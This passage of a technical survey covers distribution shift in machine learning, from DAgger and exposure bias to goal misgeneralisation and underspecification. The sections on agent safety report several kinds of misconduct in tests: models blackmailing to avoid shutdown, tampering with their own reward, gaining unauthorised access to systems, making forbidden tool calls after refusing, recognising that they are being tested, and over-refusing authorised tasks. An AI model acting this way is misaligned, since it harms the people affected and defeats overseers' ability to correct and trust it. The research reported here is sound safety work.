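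The εT² bound is a worst case because it assumes nothing about recovery from mistakes. Some tasks do reach this quadratic growth, but driving on a wide, empty road probably would not. The uεT bound requires a model that is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to, and an expert who can recover from them. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is close to T, and the uεT bound is no better than εT².

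### DAgger

A model is unlikely to be accurate on its own inputs unless its training data include some like them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for collecting them:

1. The expert drives, and the developer records each observation with the expert's action.
2. The developer trains a model on these pairs.
3. The model drives, and the developer records the observations.
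4. The expert labels each new observation with the action he or she would have taken there.
5. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole set.
6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5, then keeps the model that does best in validation.

In step 3, the expert can also take over from the model on some randomly chosen turns. This keeps a poor early model from filling the data with situations that a better one would never get into.

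Under some conditions on the loss, DAgger run for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT finds a model whose extra cost is at most uεT plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single model of the chosen kind could reach on all the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if models of that kind are too simple to handle those situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct joystick positions. Five times a second, a very simple model set the steering to a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

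When the model trained only on the human's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between several models, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

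In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right against one. The imitator often got stuck in that position. Models trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions and later models learned to jump.

### When plain imitation is enough

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that plain imitation often does as well as DAgger in theory.

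Let ρ be the probability that the model disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole sequence. If the model never disagrees, it earns the same reward as the expert, so its expected loss is at most R · ρ, where R is the largest possible total reward. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, ρ is the same whether the expert or the model is acting, because the sequences are identical up to the first disagreement. Low ρ on the expert's recordings therefore means low ρ when the model acts, with no extra factor for sequence length.

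With M candidate models and n demonstrations, the loss is at most

8R · ln(2M / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, this is about 0.8% of R, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. If the model can earn a point at every step, R grows with T, so the loss may grow in proportion to T but not to T².

This does not contradict the εT² bound, which takes the error rate as given. A model that makes independent mistakes on 1% of steps will disagree with the expert in 63% of 100-step sequences. Foster and colleagues' result implies that enough demonstrations would bring that 63% down, under several conditions:

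- The chosen kind of model can represent the expert exactly.
- Training minimises the log loss, the usual −ln loss of language models.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, instead of separate ones for each.
- The expert does not act at random. With a random expert, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator's loss hardly changed as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps. In a third experiment, a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and its loss rose with length. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to longer sequences requiring a more complex model. They gave every imitator the same network design as its expert, so the first condition held by construction.

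The kart experiment almost certainly violated that condition, since a weighted sum of pixel colours can hardly reproduce how a human plays. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state, and the imitator did not. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say such differences are common in robotics, where people and robots have different senses and bodies. A learner that can't copy the expert everywhere must make some mistakes, and they argue that it then needs to interact with its environment.

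Text generators can also violate the first condition, for example when a limited model learns from all the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then grow with length again. If the best available model differs from the source of the text by a squared distance d² over whole sequences, next-token training can produce a model at a squared distance of order d²H, where H is the number of tokens. With d² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is of order 0.1.

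Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no loss that sums errors over tokens, including those used in methods like DAgger, can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyse is computationally impractical.

### Text generators and their own mistakes

In ordinary training, a language model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it also has to continue its own output. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias" because training exposes the model only to human text.

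He, Zhang and colleagues measured how much harm exposure bias does in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019). They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 20 words of an article, and then added either more of the real article or text the model had generated. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, these last 20 words should have been clearly better after the real article, and the difference should have grown with the length of the added text.

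On automatic measures of quality and diversity the difference was about 1% or less, with no clear growth. Human raters, who scored the new words from 0 to 5, also found little difference:

| Words of extension | Quality after real text | Quality after model's text | Consistency after real text | Consistency after model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
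| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

He and colleagues then damaged the real text. Shuffling its words reduced quality by 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model generated more text, which they call self-recovery. They point out that the log losses of all the tokens sum to the log loss of the whole sequence, so next-token training does fit the distribution the model samples from. Foster and colleagues' proof starts from the same fact.

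These results concern fluency. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of an air force officer by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City", which reads well enough but is apparently invented. A Wikipedia-style paragraph has many acceptable continuations, so an error in one sentence need not make the next one worse, and u in the bound is therefore small.

Errors do more damage in tasks with one right answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the length at which half its runs are still perfect is

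ln 0.5 / ln p

or 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. But p did not stay constant. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of those tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers counted a step as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the further drop came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

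Larger models were no less affected by errors in the history than smaller ones. Models that write out their reasoning before each answer were largely unaffected, which *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) treats as an established finding. The paper also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. In the paper's own tests, models kept an accurate count when they only had to write down a number and add one at each step, so the difficulty of a single step also matters.

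Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a history full of errors with more errors. If so, the language model may be failing because it continues a familiar pattern, unlike the driver, whose failure comes from the unfamiliar view from the verge.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. For training, the developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise z:

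xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · z

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so the image gradually disappears. The network learns to predict z from xₜ and t. To generate a picture, the developer starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a little of the noise, and gives the result back to the network for the next step. After the first step, every input is a partly denoised image produced from the network's own predictions, not a real image with noise added.

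The predicted noise implies an estimate of the finished image, and this estimate goes into the next input with some weight w. A random error of size e in the estimate adds (w · e)² to the variance of that input. *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Discriminator Guided Diffusion Models* (2023), crediting Ning and colleagues, reports that inputs during generation always vary more than the training inputs for the same step. The network therefore receives an image slightly noisier than the step number indicates. This makes its next prediction less accurate, which makes the following input worse, as *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. On the small images of CIFAR-10, *Alleviating Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models through Sampling with Shifted Time Steps* (2023) found that error built up slowly but steadily.

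The number of steps used to generate an image also provides indirect evidence of exposure bias. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that models trained with 1,000 steps mostly gave their best images when generating with 100 to 300. More steps should help, because each step is an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller. The paper attributes the result to exposure bias, since errors have fewer chances to accumulate over fewer steps.

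That paper's remedy is to perturb the training inputs so that the network learns to handle imperfect ones. This takes less work than DAgger because it uses random noise in place of the model's real errors. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces Epsilon Scaling, which requires no retraining. It rescales the predicted noise during generation, which brings the inputs closer to those in training and significantly improves the images.

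### On-policy distillation

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on texts the teacher has generated, which is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the texts, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each position towards the teacher's, given the same preceding text.

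This is DAgger with the teacher as the expert. It removes DAgger's main practical difficulty, because a teacher model can label any number of texts without a human. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all its earlier data, the usual on-policy objective uses only texts from the current student. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this objective as the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(S|T), the same measure that MAUVE uses to compare collections of text. S and T are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each possible response to a prompt. The divergence weights each response by S, so only responses the student might write count.

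As a side effect, that weighting makes the objective penalize a student heavily for giving bad answers but only mildly for missing good ones, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Suppose the teacher divides its probability equally between two good answers. A student that always gives the first has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Another student gives each good answer 45% of the time, and 10% of the time gives a bad one to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.001%. Its divergence is higher, at about 0.83. The same paper lists memory use as another drawback, because conventional versions compare the two models over the whole vocabulary at every position of a long text.

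*DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods scored higher than off-policy ones on instruction-following tests but usually trained more slowly. Combining an on-policy method with the paper's own technique gave the best results. The gain from on-policy training fits the theory, since a small student often can't represent its teacher exactly. But it does not prove that fewer compounding errors were the cause, because on-policy methods often change the loss as well as the data.

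The gain can also depend on how many attempts the student gets. Researchers often report pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is correct. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that in some settings the improvement persisted or grew as K increased, while in others it turned into a drop in pass@K at large K.

A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before distillation, the student solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 10%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 20% to 40%, but pass@50 falls from almost 100% to 50%. A developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best should therefore compare students at that number of attempts. The paper also proposes a score for choosing a teacher for a given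 K, which ranked pairs of teachers correctly in 83.6% of comparisons.

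## Safety training that covered chat but not agent tasks

The Mario imitator that got stuck against obstacles had lost the ability to play. An agent can also keep its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but use them for something its developers did not want, as happened in a simple video game. A related problem appeared when developers trained chat assistants to behave well, mostly in conversation, and then gave them tools such as access to email.

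### A coin that always lay at the end

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so an agent could not just memorise a route. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

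The agents crossed the test levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, and going right seems to be easier to learn. The coin's position is a shortcut, like the traces an X-ray machine leaves on its images, but here it affects what the agent tries to reach.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the coin and continued past it, but a test score alone could hide this. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, presumably because the coin often lay in its path, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

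Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Changing 2% of the levels made the agents go for the coin far more often in the test, and changing more levels helped further. In the replication's training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level.

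The 2% is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues used a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Losing a skill or pursuing another goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, it acts competently but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is correct, so it differs from the problem of a badly specified reward, where an agent scores highly by doing something unwanted.

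To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first is that it is seeking some goal R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of each goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is the corresponding sum over fixed programs that seek no goal. If the reward in the test is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, −ln p for an agent that walked to the goal's old position was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the first was overwhelmingly more probable. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was seeking a goal was only about 7%.

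This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to infer the goal from behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall instead of simply going right, so the team made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line. Colour and shape always went together in training, so training didn't determine which one the agent should follow. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

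An agent that gets stuck can mostly cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes. Testing those skills would not reveal the wrong goal.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model reads emails showing that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

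*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in training. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. Here P covers the chats and Q covers tasks in which the model acts on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues considered two other explanations: the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities. They now think that the model mostly fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where many stories depict AIs that behave badly. Three results support this:

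- A scaled-down version of the safety training, applied to a smaller model, reduced the misconduct only slightly and soon stopped helping.
- In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.
- Training on new fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, although the later training stayed the same.

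The last result is limited evidence about the original cause, because a remedy can work without removing that cause. Training and test also differed in more than the use of tools. Most of the chat-based safety exercises contained a harmful request from a user, but nobody in the office scenario asks for blackmail. A model that had learned only to refuse harmful requests could not apply that lesson there.

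### What reduced the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different data and measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers in which the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
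| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little. The advice data worked much better, even though it contained only chats in which the user had to decide what to do. Its quality mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

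Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader set of automated tests that did not resemble the training. Training on similar dilemmas brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Once developers train on a test's scenarios, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other scenarios.

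As another remedy, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat exercises, leaving the user's requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for these requests, yet misconduct in the agent tests fell faster during training. They call the improvement small but significant. Perhaps the model became less likely to treat the presence of tools as a sign that different behaviour was appropriate.

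Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. Anthropic was also testing its own models with its own tests. It has since described further failures in simulated agent tasks, which it regards as early warning signs rather than real incidents.

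Training that rewards cheating can also cause such behaviour, even without a gap in coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 exercises that allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. In simulated agent tasks, the model then attacked computer systems outside its assignment and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several released Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Adding more safety examples might not fully undo what the model learned from the exercises. All tool calls were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often such a model would do this in real use.

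### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Other researchers have compared chat and tool use more directly. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law in one version for plain chat and two for a model with tools. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected data or omitting a required approval. The table covers the version with tools and ordinary wording:

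| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat but then made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of those. Command R looks safest because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

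Some of the gap may not be due to tools. The versions with tools named specific ones, so the wording changed too, and a model that refuses inconsistently would also sometimes respond differently to two chat versions of the same request. The models are also fairly small or old. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only fell from 63% to 39%.

Larger models also show a gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that each sometimes refused in words and made a forbidden tool call in the same run. Even with a safety reminder, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5% of the attempts to provoke it. They judged refusal by the wording of the final message, which came after all the tool calls, so a model may sometimes have fetched private data and then declined to reveal it. Such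 a refusal still has some value, but it would come too late if the call had transferred money.

Counting only refusals can also hide an agent's failure to complete tasks it is allowed to do. Yang, Mi and Huang (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, varied separately whether a task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

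Researchers disagree about whether more training is the answer. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse, which reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50%. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the model receives does not include this. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions from outside. The argument is convincing for a payment the user may not have approved, because training cannot tell the model whether the user approved it. It is less convincing for blackmail, since a model does not need to know its exact permissions to recognise blackmail as wrong.

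### Tests that a model can recognise

Inputs in safety tests are distributed differently from those in ordinary use, and a model may be able to tell them apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real use. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly, the misbehaviour rate measured in testing is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 1.1%. If it classifies 5% of real situations as tests, the misbehaviour rate in real use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%.

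The recognition rates in this example are close to measured ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of conventional test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

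*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme separation, with twelve models scoring AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for telling tests from real use. Newer models from the same company did better than older ones. The real examples included a large share of coding sessions, which may be harder to tell from tests. In a separate comparison of six models, all were more likely to judge a real conversation genuine if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers, so the choice of conversations can change which model seems best at recognising tests.

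A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of the alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals or cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures may understate recognition, because a model can notice something without writing it down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own measurements. Neither measure shows by itself that recognition changed the model's behaviour.

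A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If a strange task also occurs in real use, the model may suspect a test there too, so the result can still represent its behaviour in real use. An unrealistic file system or a fictional company is a worse problem because it occurs only in the test.

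A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but it was connected. Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released versions. Anthropic now advises testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment that may be false.

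### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests by reusing conversations with an earlier model:

1. They drew a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of each kind served as a forecast.
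4. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, its predictions were right 92% of the time, while those based on the collection were right 54% of the time.

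Forecasting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

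To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. Users' prompts were then the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The change in prompts between releases therefore mattered less, which is consistent with the modest effect of time that Seegmiller and Preum found.

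Outsiders can use public conversations instead, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

Agent tasks are harder to simulate than chats because a model's actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the imitating model received the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

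Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also cannot show how a model will use abilities its predecessors lacked. For example, chats without tools would have contained nothing like the office scenario in which Claude blackmailed an employee.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. It was also worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so a test that ended early could miss the failure. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model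 to retain its instructions for longer. OpenAI says that improving the model on those tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use.

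## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Training corrects a model only for its errors on the training examples. Two models can agree on all of those examples and disagree on other inputs, and the training data cannot determine which is right on those other inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this for inputs outside the training support.

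Suppose every answer is yes or no, and 20% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training. Two worlds could have opposite correct answers for those inputs and the same answers for all others. Both worlds would produce the same training data, so a developer would end up with the same model in both. Each of the model's answers on the new inputs is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its errors on them add up to 20% of deployment inputs across the two worlds. The model therefore gets at least 10% of deployment inputs wrong in at least one world.

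### Equally accurate models under stress tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data. This matters when the models behave differently in deployment.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

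dI/dt = β · (S / N) · I − I / D

where S of the N people in the population can still catch the disease, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first S / N is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day. The share of people infected at the peak is

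1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which is about 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started. The model had the right equations, since the team had used them to generate the data. Epidemiologists get around the problem with other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

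The team then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on far more images, with different seeds and starting values. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

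| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because their models differed in ordinary accuracy by tens of points, whereas these copies differed by tenths of a point. Ordinary accuracy can therefore help distinguish a good classifier from a poor one even when it doesn't help choose between copies of the same classifier.

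Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers. On the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields:

- Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and two with similar calibration on familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one.
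- A hundred versions of the language model BERT chose which person a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. The correlation between their choices and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.
- A thousand linear models predicted eye pressure from different selections of near-interchangeable genetic variants. Their accuracy was similar for British participants but varied widely for others, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.14.

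### Permitted shortcuts and useful shortcuts

Underspecification helps to distinguish shortcuts that are necessary for a good test score from those that are not. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. All the models relied on these details to some extent. After these changes, two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary data, so a developer could have removed that shortcut.

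Other shortcuts improve the test score. One skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. A developer who chose models by test score would keep the shortcut, because removing it would lower the score.

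Retraining a model with new random seeds can reveal an unnecessary shortcut if the copies behave differently, but agreement between copies proves little. CoinRun's training levels didn't determine which goal the agents should learn, yet the trained agents generally ran to the end of the level, so the training method apparently favoured the same goal each time. Sun and colleagues' weather models also started from different random weights, and all those trained without strong cyclones got Hurricane Lee wrong in the same way.

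The ResNet-50 copies, which differed only in their seeds, all scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, so the choice of seed explains almost none of their poor performance. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term, accounts for differences between copies, which can be small compared with the failure the copies share. However, D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only seeds understates the range of possible models, because developers also make many other arbitrary choices.

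### Later evidence on random seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that when test data come from the training distribution, the random seed matters less than test scores suggest. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds, and the best and worst scores differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their lead came from which images happened to be in that first half.

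As an exception, Jordan reports that seeds do produce large real differences when the training and test distributions differ. His results therefore support the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues. Models trained with different seeds are almost equally good on P, so picking the highest scorer means choosing nearly at random among models that may differ on Q.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), for example, fine-tuned two versions of CLIP with five random seeds each, which changed only the order of the training examples. Most copies did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, but one copy of one version and two of the other did much worse on all three. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends the point to medical imaging research. If two copies of one model can differ significantly,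 researchers need stronger evidence to claim that their model beats another. That work is preliminary and relies on simulation.

All of this evidence comes from models that researchers can afford to train many times, and researchers are unlikely to retrain a frontier language model 50 times to compare the copies.

### A limit on the error in deployment

How bad can a model's error become if P and Q differ? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for problems with two classes. If H is the set of models that a developer could choose from, then for every model f in H

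Err_Q(f) ≤ Err_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here Err_P(f) is the model's error on the training distribution, which a held-back test can estimate.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the inputs are from the point of view of the models in H. Take any two of these models, g and h, and compare how often they disagree in training and in deployment. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair can produce:

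½ d(P, Q) = max | Pr_P[g(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_Q[g(x) ≠ h(x)] |

The last term is the combined error of the best single model for both distributions:

λ = min [ Err_P(g) + Err_Q(g) ]

If λ is large, no model in H does well on both.

The proof compares f with that best model, g*. In deployment, f can be wrong only where g* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than in training. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most Err_P(f) + Err_P(g*). Adding these bounds gives the formula.

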